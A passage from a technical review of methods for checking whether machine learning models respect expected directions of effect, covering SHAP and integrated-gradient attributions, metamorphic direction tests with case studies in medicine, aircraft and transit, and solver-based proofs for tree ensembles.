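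Some analysts therefore summarise direction by the correlation between an input and its SHAP values, as *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) does for models that score the output of language models. This is better than reading signs, but it is still an average. In the example with 100 sites, suppose shaking is independent of which sites are reversed, and a second input marks the reversed sites. The random-baseline SHAP value for shaking then has a slope of +0.7 at the 70 correct sites and −0.3 at the 30 reversed ones. The correlation across all sites is +0.66, which most readers would take as confirming the expected direction.

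Another option is to choose a reference point that makes the sign of a SHAP value meaningful. *An XAI framework for robust and transparent data-driven wind turbine power curve* (2023) covers models that predict a turbine's output from wind speed, air density and turbulence. Most earlier work on such models measured SHAP values from the average conditions, but this paper recommends measuring them from the minimum of each input. Every recorded wind speed is then at or above the reference, so wind speed can't have a negative SHAP value in a model whose output never falls as wind speed rises.

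*From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) explains house prices by comparing pairs of houses and counts how often the attributions have the expected sign, such as positive for floor area and negative for traffic noise. A high count is weak evidence against reversals, because an attribution covers the whole difference between two houses, and the predicted price can fall over part of that range and still end up higher.

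### Why SHAP values can rise while the prediction falls

If a model never reverses an input's effect, baseline SHAP values will respect the direction too, as long as the other inputs stay fixed. The proof is short. Raise input $j$ of a case from $a$ to $b$ and subtract the old SHAP value from the new one. The terms $v(S)$ do not involve input $j$, so they cancel, and what remains is

$$\phi_j(b) - \phi_j(a) = \sum_{S \not\ni j} w_S \left[ f(b, \mathbf{x}_S, \mathbf{x}'_{\text{rest}}) - f(a, \mathbf{x}_S, \mathbf{x}'_{\text{rest}}) \right].$$

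The weights $w_S$ are the positive fractions in the definition, the inputs $\mathbf{x}_S$ keep the values of the case, and the inputs $\mathbf{x}'_{\text{rest}}$ take reference values. Each bracket is an all-else-equal effect. If no bracket is negative, the sum cannot be negative. This also holds for the random-baseline version, which averages the sum over many reference cases.

A SHAP value can change in the correct direction when the model's prediction does not, so SHAP can miss reversals. Only the bracket in which every other input keeps its own value is certain to describe the actual case, and its weight is $1/n$. The other brackets compare predictions for hybrids, which take some inputs from the case and the rest from the reference. If the effect is correct for most of the hybrids, the SHAP value can rise with the input even though the prediction for the actual case falls.

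In a credit model that Chen tested, an input's SHAP value rose while the prediction moved in the wrong direction. The model was a small neural network with nine inputs, and it ranked borrowers about as well as a model built to respect the known directions. Chen took one borrower and added a payment 30 to 59 days late. The predicted probability of default should have gone up, but it fell by 0.015, while the baseline SHAP value for that input increased. The change in the borrower's prediction had a weight of one eighth in that SHAP value, rather than one ninth, because one of the other inputs was already at its reference value of zero. Since SHAP values must add up to the prediction minus the baseline, the values of the other inputs fell by more than this one rose. Anyone who looked only at the SHAP value for late payments would have missed the reversal, as would readers of the SHAP plots for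 the bladder cancer model and a model of earthquake ground failure.

A typical SHAP plot gives an even weaker comparison. Each dot is one case, with the input's value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical axis, and the other inputs differ from dot to dot. Take the model $f = x_1 x_2$ with non-negative inputs. With a reference of zero for both inputs, the SHAP value of $x_1$ is $x_1 x_2 / 2$. A case with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 5$ gets 2.5, and a case with $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 1$ gets 1. The dots go down from left to right, even though the model has the correct direction, since raising $x_1$ with $x_2$ fixed never lowers the prediction.

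*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) gives a medical example of the same mismatch. When the analysts changed one patient's age, the prediction changed very differently from the SHAP plot for age, because changing age can also alter the SHAP values of all the other inputs. The paper proposes adding a band to the plot to show how far the prediction and the SHAP curve may differ. In an additive model, the two differ only by a constant.

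### Which attribution methods preserve which directions

Chen compares baseline Shapley with integrated gradients. Integrated gradients averages the model's slope in input $j$ along a straight line from the reference case to the actual case, then multiplies that average by the change in input $j$. This method works only for models with usable slopes, which rules out trees.

For each kind of monotonicity, Chen asks whether the attributions are guaranteed to behave sensibly when the model does:

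| Property of the model | Matching property of the attributions | Baseline Shapley | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raising the input never lowers the output | Raising the input never lowers its attribution | Yes | No |
| Raising the input never lowers the output | An input above its reference value never gets a negative attribution | Yes | Yes |
| One input matters more than another when their values are equal | At equal values and a reference of zero for both, it gets at least as much per unit | Yes | Yes |
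| One input matters more than another at all values | It always gets at least as much per unit | No | Yes |

Integrated gradients gets a "No" because it follows a straight line from the reference to the case, and that line shifts whenever the case changes. For $f = x_1x_2/(x_1+x_2)$ with a reference of zero, raising $x_1$ from 1 to 3 while $x_2$ stays at 1 raises the output from 0.50 to 0.75, but the attribution of $x_1$ falls from 0.25 to 0.19. In the credit example, integrated gradients also gave the late payment a smaller attribution after the change, but Chen points out that this proves nothing, because the same can happen in a correct model.

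Baseline Shapley can misrank inputs per unit when their effect levels off. In Chen's example, $f = \log(1 + 10x_1 + 9x_2)$, a unit of $x_1$ always matters more than a unit of $x_2$. At $x_1 = 4$ and $x_2 = 1$, the Shapley attributions are about 2.7 and 1.3, or 0.7 and 1.3 per unit, so the less important input appears to matter nearly twice as much. The totals are in the right order, which a theorem restated in *Explaining Risks* (2025) guarantees whenever one input adds at least as much as the other to every set of known inputs. The theorem does not cover amounts per unit. Integrated gradients gives about 0.80 and 0.72 per unit, which is the correct order.

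These guarantees can also show that a model has broken a rule. For the borrower in the credit example, before the extra late payment, integrated gradients assigned less to each payment at least 90 days late than to each payment 60 to 89 days late. This can't happen in a model that always treats the longer delay as more serious, so the network must have broken that rule somewhere. Baseline Shapley gave a similar result, but it has no such guarantee, and in one case it put the two in the wrong order for a model that Chen had built to follow the rule.

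### Conditional SHAP and inputs the model ignores

None of the guarantees for baseline Shapley extends to conditional SHAP when inputs are correlated. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard, so the missing guarantees matter in practice.

Sundararajan and Najmi give an example with the model $f = 100x + y$ and three equally likely cases, where $(x, y)$ is (1, 1), (1, 0) or (0, 1). The average prediction is 67.3. In the case (1, 0), knowing that $y$ is 0 raises the expected prediction to 100, because $x$ must then be 1. In the case (1, 1), knowing that $y$ is 1 lowers it to 51, because $x$ may then be 0. The conditional SHAP value of $y$ is +16.1 for (1, 0) and −7.9 for (1, 1). With $x$ at 1, raising $y$ from 0 to 1 increases the prediction by 1 but lowers the SHAP value of $y$ by 24. A reader of the SHAP values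 would wrongly conclude that the model had reversed the effect of $y$.

Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026) prove a more extreme result in *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* Suppose a model uses only input $B$, so that its prediction is $g(B)$, and the table also contains an input $R$ that the model ignores. For a case in which $R = r$, the conditional SHAP value of $R$ is

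$$\phi_R = \tfrac{1}{2}\left( E[g(B) \mid R = r] - E[g(B)] \right).$$

This is half the difference between the average prediction for cases with that value of $R$ and the average for all cases. Its sign depends entirely on how $R$ and $B$ are related in the data, so it can flip for the same model in a data set where they are related differently.

For example, a model of concrete strength might predict 40 MPa for dry mixes and 30 MPa for wet ones, without using the column that records whether a mix contains an admixture. Half of all mixes are dry, so the average prediction is 35 MPa. At one plant, 80% of the mixes with the admixture are dry, so their average prediction is 38 MPa and the admixture gets a SHAP value of +1.5. At another plant, only 20% of them are dry, so the average is 32 MPa and the admixture gets −1.5. The admixture's all-else-equal effect in the model is zero at both plants.

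The paper establishes the sign flip by proof, and its experiments test a related weakness, in which duplicated inputs share the credit. When Mohseni and colleagues added exact copies of 20 inputs to a malware detector's data, the originals lost 49.5% of their SHAP credit, close to the predicted half. A second type of detector gave much more erratic results, and they attribute this to how its trees choose between identical columns. The losses therefore partly reflect how the trees were built, so the experiment is not a clean test of the theory. They also prove that the random-baseline version has the opposite fault when inputs are correlated, because it can run the model on combinations of inputs that no real case has.

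The conditional average is also hard to estimate. With continuous measurements, often no other row of the data shares any value with the case being explained. Knowing one input then identifies the case completely, so whichever input comes first in the random order gets all the credit. Sundararajan and Najmi show that every input then has the same SHAP value, so the signs depend only on whether the prediction is above or below average. Analysts can avoid this by smoothing the data or fitting a model of the inputs, but the results then depend on how they do it.

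### Important inputs without a direction

Many SHAP charts rank inputs by the average size of their SHAP values, regardless of sign. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) prove in *φ-Table* that such a ranking carries no information about direction. For example, an input that enters a model as $x^2$, with values spread evenly around zero, can have the largest SHAP values but no overall upward or downward trend.

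Their φ-table adds a direction to the ranking. It takes the inputs with the largest average SHAP values, fits a straight-line model to the black-box predictions, and reports each coefficient with its uncertainty. To test it, they simulated data with two inputs that had a true linear effect and several that did not, including a symmetric curve, an interacting pair and pure noise. The rank correlation between SHAP importance and coefficient size averaged 0.46 over 100 repetitions with 2,500 cases each. On average, 55.6% of the top-ranked inputs had no clear direction. The table always got the sign right for the two linear inputs and assigned a strong direction to inputs without one at a rate of 7.3%.

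The 55.6% figure depends on how many directionless inputs the designers included, so it isn't an estimate for engineering models. On a real data set of concrete strengths, 98% of the top-ranked inputs had a clear direction in a random forest. But the straight-line summary reproduced only 61% of the variation in the forest's predictions, and the other 39% could include local reversals. Even a clear coefficient can't rule them out. For the 100 sites, the coefficient would be about +0.4, with a narrow confidence interval given enough data.

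Comparisons of SHAP with ICE can also confuse size with direction. In *Explainable AI for Correct Root Cause Analysis of Product Quality*, Muaz, Sajid and colleagues (2025) studied injection moulding, in which a machine presses molten plastic into a mould. They ran 77 combinations of six machine settings 20 times each, weighed the products, and trained a random forest and a neural network to predict the weight. Both models had an average error below 0.05%. The researchers wanted to identify which setting was responsible when a product's weight was wrong.

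Muaz and colleagues scored each setting in two ways, by the absolute SHAP value and by the standard deviation of the ICE curve. When they moved one setting away from its middle value, SHAP almost always identified that setting as the cause. ICE always identified packing time, which is how long the machine maintains pressure after filling the mould. The pattern was the same when they predicted flatness instead of weight. They conclude that SHAP finds the correct cause and attribute the difference to interactions between the settings.

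The data contained interactions, but the two scores would disagree even without them. In a linear model, the absolute SHAP value is the size of the slope times the distance from the average, so a setting at its average scores zero. The spread of an ICE curve is the size of the slope times the spread of values tried, which is the same for every product. SHAP therefore picks out what is unusual about this product, while ICE picks out the setting with the most influence over its tested range. SHAP was the better choice here for finding the cause of a deviation. This result has no bearing on direction, because both scores discard the sign. A falling ICE curve has the same standard deviation as its rising mirror image.

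### What each display can detect

Suppose the direction prior is that the output never falls as the input rises. If a model obeys this prior, its ICE, partial dependence and ALE curves never fall, and neither does the input's baseline or random-baseline SHAP value when only that input changes in a single case. A fall in any of these displays therefore proves that the model contains a reversal, but a rising display does not rule one out.

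| Display | What a fall establishes | What a rise can miss |
|---|---|---|
| ICE curve | A reversal for that case, possibly at an unrealistic combination | Reversals in cases not plotted or between the values tried |
| Partial dependence | A reversal for at least one case, possibly at an unrealistic combination | Any reversal outweighed by correct effects elsewhere |
| ALE | A reversal within one interval of a recorded case | Reversals outweighed by other cases in the same interval |
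| Baseline or random-baseline SHAP, one input of one case changed | A reversal for the case or for a hybrid of it and a reference case | A reversal for the case itself |
| SHAP plot across different cases | Nothing, unless the model is additive in that input | A reversal in part of the data, or one hidden by interactions |
| Conditional SHAP | Nothing, if inputs are correlated | Any reversal |
| Ranking by average absolute SHAP value | No direction to read | Any reversal |

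ICE curves are the best of these for finding reversals. Goldstein and colleagues mark the recorded value of the input on each curve. A fall close to that mark deserves more attention than one at the far end, where the combination of inputs may be impossible. With thousands of cases, the curves overlap and a few reversed ones are easy to miss, but a computer can check the differences between neighbouring points on each curve against the stated tolerance.

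## How can a model's responses be tested directly?

In a direction test, the tester takes a real case, changes one input by a chosen step, reruns the model and checks which way the prediction moved. Checking each step of an ICE curve by computer is a simple form of this test, but the tester doesn't need to produce a curve. The tester also doesn't need to know the correct output for the changed case, and the test works on any model that returns predictions.

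### Running the test

The tester starts from a completed direction prior. Let $s$ be $+1$ if the output should rise and $-1$ if it should fall, and let $\varepsilon$ be the tolerance.

1. Take a recorded case $\mathbf{x}_i$ within the prior's range.
2. Move the input by the chosen step, along with anything that has to give way, and keep the rest fixed. Call the result $\mathbf{x}'_i$.
3. If $\mathbf{x}'_i$ is outside the range or physically impossible, discard the pair and count the discard.
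4. Run the model on both cases and compute the wrong-way change, $w_i = -s\,[f(\mathbf{x}'_i) - f(\mathbf{x}_i)]$.
5. Record a violation if $w_i > \varepsilon$.

After $n$ valid pairs, the violation rate is

$$V = \frac{\text{number of pairs with } w_i > \varepsilon}{n}.$$

The tester also records the largest $w_i$ and the inputs at which it occurred. A model that reverses the effect by 0.6 MPa in 30% of tests may be less dangerous than one that reverses it by 15 MPa in 1% of tests, especially if that 1% lies where engineers look for designs.

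A tester can check both models on the 100 invented concrete mixes from the first section, using a tolerance of 0.5 MPa and a prior that covers water-to-cement ratios from 0.30 to 0.70. The tester raises each mix's ratio to the next value in the table. The ten wettest mixes are already at the highest ratio, which leaves 90 tests. Model A fails two of them, a violation rate of 2.2%. Its largest change in the wrong direction is 3 MPa, at a ratio of 0.30. Model B passes every test. Model A would also pass if the prior covered only ratios from 0.40 to 0.60.

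Step 3 matters most when inputs are correlated. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) examines this with two size measurements, mean radius and mean perimeter, whose correlation is about 0.998. When random changes moved them independently, 66.4% of the altered cases landed in regions with hardly any real data. The share was 11.7% when the changes preserved the correlation, and 9.8% for unaltered real cases. A test that changes the radius but not the perimeter would therefore mostly measure how the model extrapolates.

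The violation rate also depends on the size of the step. In a tree model, a small step often crosses no split, so the prediction stays the same and the test counts as a pass. Rates for two models are comparable only if the tester used the same cases, steps and tolerance for both.

A model can pass every direction test and still respond far too weakly. Abrams's formula gives a 3.7 MPa fall in concrete strength when the water-cement ratio rises from 0.45 to 0.50, but a model that predicts a fall of only 0.1 MPa would still pass. *LAWFUL* (2026) describes a stricter test that applies the same physical change to a learned model and a known law, then compares their responses in a common quantity. Unlike a direction test, which needs only the expected sign of the effect, this test needs a trusted formula.

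### Testing when nobody knows the correct output

The direction test is a form of metamorphic testing. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) sets out the vocabulary. An oracle is any means of deciding whether a single output is correct. Many programs have no practical oracle, so the tester runs the program on a source input and a follow-up input derived from it, then checks a relation between the two outputs. In a direction test, that relation is the sign of the change. An invariance relation requires the output to stay the same within the tolerance, for example when someone renumbers the points of a grid. Hydrologists have used such relations to test models of river flow.

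Passing a test gives evidence only about faults that could have made it fail. Li and colleagues planted ten faults in a fluid-flow simulator and checked several relations on each version. Checking conservation of mass revealed faults in boundary conditions and scaling, while checking mirror symmetry revealed mixed-up physical quantities and wrong connections between grid points. The renumbering check revealed none of the ten faults, because none depended on the numbering. Similarly, passing tests on water does not show that a concrete model responds correctly to fly ash.

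### What zero failures shows

Suppose a fraction $p$ of all possible tests of some kind would fail. The chance that $n$ independent random tests all pass is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for $p$ gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If 300 random tests produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate is about 1%. If the true rate were higher than that, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5%. With 3,000 tests and no failures, the bound drops to about 0.1%.

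The bound applies only to the population the tester sampled, with the same step and tolerance. Tests on a producer's past mixes bound the violation rate for similar mixes, but an optimiser may propose very different ones. The bound also doesn't measure the size of the remaining violations. It never reaches zero, so ruling out every reversal requires a proof over all inputs.

The tests must also be independent. Twenty steps along each of 15 ICE curves make 300 comparisons, but a model that handles one step of a curve correctly probably handles the next one correctly too. A cautious tester would therefore count only 15 cases, which gives a bound of about 18%.

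A small random sample of tests can easily miss a small region where the model fails. If each random test of Model A has a 2.2% chance of failure, fifty tests would all pass about one time in three.

### The clearest measurement: bladder cancer

The best measurement of reversals in a trained model comes from the bladder cancer study by Abbas and colleagues. Of its 435 patients, 153 had a recurrence. The models used 18 inputs, including the seven with known directions. Abbas and colleagues divided the patients into five parts and trained each model on four parts at a time. They did this for ten different divisions, which gave 50 versions of each model. They then ran the direction tests on each version, using the patients in its training set.

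| Input made worse | Tests in which predicted risk fell | Largest fall, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Carcinoma in situ (a flat, high-grade cancer of the bladder lining) | 90.2% | 20.2 |
| Tumour stage | 74.3% | 21.8 |
| Tumour grade | 74.3% | 17.5 |
| Age | 40.0% | 20.4 |
| Tumour diameter | 26.6% | 6.6 |
| Number of tumours | 19.7% | 11.9 |
| Rate of earlier recurrences | 7.6% | 10.8 |

The ordinary XGBoost model's average reversal rate over the seven inputs was 47.5%, and it ranged from 40.1% to 53.6% across the 50 versions. A random forest had a similar rate.

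The averages need careful interpretation because Abbas and colleagues counted any fall in predicted risk, however small, and the table gives only the worst case for each input. The steps also differ in size. Carcinoma in situ goes from absent to present, whereas age moves only to the next age found among the patients. Some of the changed records may also describe impossible patients. The stage scale runs from Ta through T1 to Tis, which is itself carcinoma in situ, so moving a T1 patient without carcinoma in situ up one stage produces a contradictory record. None of these problems could explain falls of 20 percentage points for carcinoma in situ, which is recorded only as present or absent.

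The usual checks didn't reveal the reversed effects. The ranking score, the area under the curve (AUC), was 0.718 for the ordinary model and 0.723 for the one constrained to follow all seven directions, a difference well within chance ($p = 0.47$). Calibration, the match between predicted and observed risk, looked fine after a routine correction. That correction passes every prediction through the same rising curve, so it can't change which of two predictions is higher or remove a reversal.

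Logistic regression, a simpler model, was no less prone to reversed effects. It adds up the inputs with fixed weights and converts the total to a probability, so raising an input moves the prediction in the same direction for every patient. The weight for carcinoma in situ had the wrong sign in all 50 versions of the model, the weight for grade in 47 and that for stage in 41. The overall violation rate was 41.1%.

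Those figures can be used to separate reversals in the overall trend from local reversals. In a linear model, each input fails either all of its tests or none, so a 41.1% failure rate across 350 combinations (seven inputs in 50 versions) means about 144 wrong signs. Carcinoma in situ, grade and stage account for 138 of them, which leaves about 6 out of 200, or 3%, for the other four inputs. XGBoost reversed those same four inputs in 23% of tests on average. The linear model's reversals were therefore almost all on inputs whose overall trend was wrong, while XGBoost also had local reversals on other inputs.

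The clearest case of a local reversal is the number of tumours (19.7%), where the data agreed with the guidelines. Sample size is a likely reason. Abbas and colleagues calculate that a model with 18 inputs would need 1,454 patients, and that 435 patients are enough for only about five inputs.

The constrained model had no violations, as its construction guarantees, but it did not learn that worse disease means higher risk. When the data slope downwards and the constraint forbids a downward slope, the best fit is usually flat. Among the 18 inputs, stage fell to a median importance rank of 17, grade to 15 and carcinoma in situ to last. The model recovered its accuracy from the other inputs. Abbas and colleagues consider this the correct outcome, because a missing effect is safer than an inverted one. However, the zero violation rate for these inputs reflects predictions that hardly change when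 the inputs do.

They suspect that the trend is reversed because advanced disease was treated more aggressively. A second British trial had the same pattern for stage. Leaving out 37 patients with short follow-up does not explain the reversal, because patients with higher-stage tumours also had fewer recurrences among all 472 enrolled. But they could not test the treatment explanation directly, because the trial did not measure treatment intensity separately from severity.

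### When the fault is in the data or the test

An extreme violation rate can also be a sign of miscoded data. Wu, E and Chen (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models*, trained three models on heart disease records from 303 patients and tested them on 61, with AUCs between 0.849 and 0.900. But when they raised ST depression, an electrocardiogram sign of poor blood supply to the heart, the predicted risk fell in 77% to 87% of tests.

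They interpret this as evidence that accurate models can contradict medical knowledge, but the cause may be swapped labels. They report that 54.5% of the patients had heart disease, while the figure in the original records of this data set is about 46%, which suggests that the two outcomes are swapped in their copy. A model trained and scored on swapped labels gets the same AUC as one trained and scored on the correct labels, but nearly all its effects point the wrong way. If so, the direction tests found a serious fault in the data file. A tester who sees rates this high should check how the output is coded before concluding that the model is wrong.

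A second experiment in the same study shows why the number of valid tests should be recorded. Wu and colleagues reversed the sign of blood pressure in the data and retrained the models. The AUC changed by at most 0.007, while the violation rate for blood pressure fell from between 31% and 67% to zero. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the rate was zero because no tests remained, since a plausibility filter had discarded every case for having a negative pressure.

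### Searching for reversals in aircraft models

Random tests are inefficient when reversals occupy a small part of the input space. In *Physics-Guided Adversarial Machine Learning for Aircraft Systems Simulation*, Ben Braiek, Reid and Khomh (2022) instead used guided search to test two neural networks trained on flight-test data from the aircraft maker Bombardier. One network, with 1,338 data points from steady flight, predicts the angle of attack, which is the angle at which the wing meets the air. The other, with only 90 such points, predicts the temperature of the wing's front edge while hot air inside the wing keeps ice off.

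With the engineers' help, they wrote down which changes should raise each output. The opposite changes should lower it.

| Output | Changes that should raise it |
|---|---|
| Angle of attack | Lower airspeed, higher weight, flaps or slats retracted |
| Wing temperature, hot air on | Higher altitude; higher temperature or pressure of the hot air; higher outside air temperature; lower airspeed; lower angle of attack |
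| Wing temperature, hot air off | Higher outside air temperature; higher pressure at the wing root; lower angle of attack |

A slower aircraft has to push the air down at a steeper angle to carry the same weight. Thinner air at altitude carries less heat away from the wing. No rule covers how flaps and slats affect the wing temperature, because the effect depends on exactly where the sensor sits. Under a separate invariance rule, input changes no larger than sensor noise should leave the prediction almost unchanged.

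For each flight point, the search could move the inputs named in a rule any distance in the stated direction. The other inputs could change only within sensor noise, and the result had to be a combination of speed, altitude and temperature that the aircraft could encounter in service. Within these limits, the search tried to make the wrong-way change as large as possible. In particle swarm search, a group of candidate inputs moves through the allowed region, and each candidate is drawn towards the inputs that produced its own largest violation so far and those that produced the group's largest. Genetic search keeps the candidates with the largest violations, mixes their values and adds random changes.

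The table gives the average number of distinct counterexamples per training set after each method had generated 903,000 inputs. The percentages are the average share of generated inputs that met the flight limits.

| Method | Angle of attack | Valid inputs | Wing temperature | Valid inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 3,186 | 31% | 67 | 90% |
| Particle swarm | 25,134 | 44% | 3,885 | 99% |
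| Genetic search | 2,161 | 28% | 56 | 82% |

The swarm produced 8 times as many distinct counterexamples as random sampling for the angle of attack and 58 times as many for the wing temperature. It kept returning to the same places, so 82% of its wing-temperature counterexamples were duplicates. Genetic search did worse than random sampling.

Only the random row can be used to estimate how common violations are, because the other methods search for them. For the wing temperature, 67 failures among some 814,000 valid inputs is a rate of about 0.008%. An engineer who ran 1,000 random tests on that network would have a better than 90% chance of seeing no failures, and could then correctly conclude that the rate was below 0.3%. The swarm still found thousands of counterexamples. A large share of the wing-temperature failures broke the invariance rule rather than reversing an effect, which points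 to an unstable network more than a backwards one. Nearly all the failures for the angle of attack were reversals.

The engineers compared the method to asking every possible what-if question automatically. They also shaped the tolerance, after an early version without one flagged a great many trivial deviations. They warned that in more complicated systems, large combined changes can have side effects that a simple rule doesn't cover, so a counterexample far from the original flight point may reflect a flaw in the rule rather than in the model.

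A search can also use a simplified copy of the model. Sharma and Wehrheim (2020), in *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models*, fit a decision tree to the predictions of the model under test. They translate the tree into logical formulas and use a solver to compute pairs of inputs for which the tree's prediction changes in the wrong direction. They run each pair through the real model. If none is a counterexample there, they retrain the tree with the new predictions and try again. In their trials on 90 models, this approach could find failures more effectively than random testing, even when the random cases were deliberately spread out. The real model may still contain a counterexample if the solver finds none in the tree.

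### Repairing a model with its counterexamples

Ben Braiek and colleagues then used the counterexamples to correct the networks. Nobody had measured the correct output for these invented flights, but the engineers knew which way it should move. Continued training (fine-tuning) therefore added a soft penalty to the ordinary error:

$$\text{penalty} = \big(\max(0,\; w - \varepsilon)\big)^2$$

Here $w$ is the wrong-way change and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance, so only larger deviations receive a substantial penalty, and small ones receive none. The table compares results on held-out flights before and after fine-tuning. The errors are root mean square errors, which weight large misses more heavily than a plain average does. The wing has two temperature sensors.

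| Network | Source of counterexamples | Violations before | Violations after | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle of attack | Random | 5,267 | 1,012 | 0.498° | 0.497° |
| | Swarm | 39,551 | 5,747 | 0.498° | 0.996° |
| | Genetic | 2,850 | 636 | 0.498° | 0.444° |
| Wing temperature | Random | 509 | 0 | 4.1 and 7.5 °C | 4.7 and 7.9 °C |
| | Swarm | 20,545 | 18 | 4.1 and 7.5 °C | 4.4 and 6.8 °C |
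| | Genetic | 459 | 4 | 4.1 and 7.5 °C | 4.0 and 7.2 °C |

Fine-tuning removed between 78% and 100% of the violations. Fine-tuning on the swarm's large collection of examples also doubled the error for the angle of attack, while using the few examples from genetic search reduced the error on both networks. The engineers said that a consistent model with an error of 1° can be more useful than an inconsistent one with an error of 0.5°.

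The removal rates probably overstate how well the method works, because Ben Braiek and colleagues rechecked violations that the same kind of search had already found on the held-out flights. A fresh search of the repaired networks could have found new violations.

### A later test of repairs

In *Metamorphic Testing of Learned Spatial Surrogates for Transit Accessibility*, Zacher and Lienkamp (2026) ran a similar cycle of testing and repair for bus planning. Their neural networks predict how much a proposed bus network would improve access to jobs, shops and services. The detailed calculation takes about two minutes per proposal and the neural network about 50 milliseconds, so an optimiser could try far more designs.

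One relation is that bus stops without routes should bring no gain, because nobody can travel by bus. To test it, the tester deletes the routes and leaves the stops in place. A network passes if the gain it predicts for these isolated stops is less than a third of the gain for connected ones. Zacher and Lienkamp first established that the detailed calculation satisfies the relation, so a wrong expectation can't explain a failure. Two of their network designs, trained in the ordinary way, predicted better than assuming no change but passed this test in only 0.2% to 0.3% of cases. An optimiser that used them could have scored well by adding stops that no bus serves.

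They then added training examples with isolated stops and a gain of zero. In one design, the pass rate rose from 0.2% to 88%, and the predictions for real regions also improved. The same remedy failed for routes cut down to short stubs, where the pass rate went from 0.6% to 0.7%. The added stub examples also lowered the pass rate for isolated stops from 88% to 59%. A third remedy, aimed at the response to a weakened bus signal, gave pass rates from 9% to 98% across ten training runs with different random starting points. After applying a remedy, the tester therefore needs to rerun every test, not only the one that failed, on several retrained copies of the model.

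In Zacher and Lienkamp's tests, each of 50 artificial scenes yields results for up to 105 kinds of destination. Results from the same scene are related, so the researchers sensibly base their uncertainty estimates on the 50 scenes instead of counting every result as independent.

### Reading slopes from a network

For a smooth neural network, the tester can calculate the slope of the output with respect to an input instead of changing the input by a finite step. *Module Parasitics-Based Current and Temperature Sensing Using Explainable Neural Networks*, a power electronics paper, uses a sensitivity analysis to draw a trained network's response curves and compare them with the curves that the physics implies. The researchers chose this over Shapley values because Shapley values show how much each input contributes, but not whether the network follows the physics.

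Nicodemus (2022) turns the network into formulas that an engineer can read. The method in *A methodology to assess and improve the physics consistency* rests on the Taylor series, which approximates a smooth function near a point $\mathbf{x}_0$ by a polynomial:

$$f(\mathbf{x}_0 + \mathbf{h}) \approx f(\mathbf{x}_0) + \sum_j \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j} h_j + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j,k} \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_j\, \partial x_k} h_j h_k$$

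Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the distance moved from $\mathbf{x}_0$. The coefficient of $h_j$ is the slope in input $j$, and its sign gives the local direction of the effect. The terms that combine two inputs show how that slope varies with another input. *NN-Poly*, which uses the same expansion for models of moving systems, computes the coefficients from the network's derivatives and assumes that all these derivatives exist.

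One polynomial is accurate only near its starting point. Around a water-to-cement ratio of 0.5, Abrams's formula with Naser's constants becomes

$$S \approx 33.7 - 70.9\,(x - 0.5) + 74.6\,(x - 0.5)^2.$$

The slope of −70.9 is correct, and at a ratio of 0.6 the polynomial is within 0.1 MPa of the formula. But the polynomial rises beyond a ratio of about 0.98, while the formula keeps falling. An engineer who relied on the polynomial in that range would report a reversal that does not exist. Nicodemus therefore divides the input space into regions and gives each its own polynomial.

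Where a regional polynomial has the wrong direction, Nicodemus adds data from that region and retrains the network. If no more data are available, a penalty based on the physics can be used instead. Nicodemus applied one for superplasticizer to a network that predicts concrete strength. Unlike a list of failed tests, regional polynomials show how far a wrong slope extends and which other inputs influence it. But they are approximations, so an engineer should confirm a suspicious slope by running the network itself on a pair of inputs. Like other methods based on slopes, this one doesn't work for tree models.

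## Can one prove that a model never reverses a relationship?

Yes, one can prove this for tree models. A tree ensemble (all the trees of a forest or boosted model together) divides the possible inputs into a finite number of box-shaped regions and makes one prediction in each, so a computer can analyze all of them at once. Proofs also exist for neural networks of moderate size. Testing individual inputs, however many, cannot replace a proof. Kumar ran one model on a grid of 1.6 billion inputs and found no violation of a particular safety rule, but a logic solver found one in 0.19 seconds.

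### From trees to a formula

The yes-or-no questions of a decision tree translate directly into nested if-then-else expressions. Kumar's worked example has two small trees that predict whether the ground at a site will slide in an earthquake:

$$h_1 = \text{if } w < 2.5 \text{ then } (\text{if } p < 0.42 \text{ then } 0.3 \text{ else } 0.5) \text{ else } (\text{if } p < 0.42 \text{ then } -0.1 \text{ else } 0.05)$$

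$$h_2 = \text{if } \ell < 1.0 \text{ then } 0.2 \text{ else } -0.3$$

Here $w$ is the depth of the groundwater in metres, and $\ell$ is the distance in kilometres to the nearest free face, an unsupported edge such as a riverbank. The peak ground acceleration $p$ measures the strength of the shaking in multiples of gravity (g). The model adds the two outputs to get the log-odds of sliding. If the sum is positive, the probability is above 50% and the model predicts that the ground will slide.

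Suppose the specification is that the model never predicts sliding where the groundwater is deeper than 5 m. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver takes a logical formula that contains arithmetic and either finds values that make it true or shows that none exist. The tester gives the solver the negation of the specification, which is that some input has $w > 5$ and $h_1 + h_2 > 0$.

1. If $w$ is above 5, it is also above 2.5, so the first tree can return only −0.1 or 0.05.
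2. The second tree returns 0.2 for sites within 1 km of a free face and −0.3 for the rest.
3. Four sums remain:

| | Shaking below 0.42 g | Shaking of 0.42 g or more |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 km from a free face | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 1 km or more from a free face | −0.40 | −0.25 |

Both sums in the first row are positive, so the model breaks the specification. The solver returns a counterexample, such as a site with groundwater at 5.5 m, a free face 0.5 km away and shaking of 0.45 g, for which the model predicts a 56% chance of sliding. If the specification covered only sites at least 1 km from a free face, both remaining sums would be negative and the solver would report that no counterexample exists, which is a proof because the result covers every input in the range.

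Kumar's full model has 100 trees with 2,380 end nodes in total, so there are far too many combinations of end nodes to list. The solver doesn't have to list them all, because an assumption such as $w > 5$ rules out branches in many trees at once.

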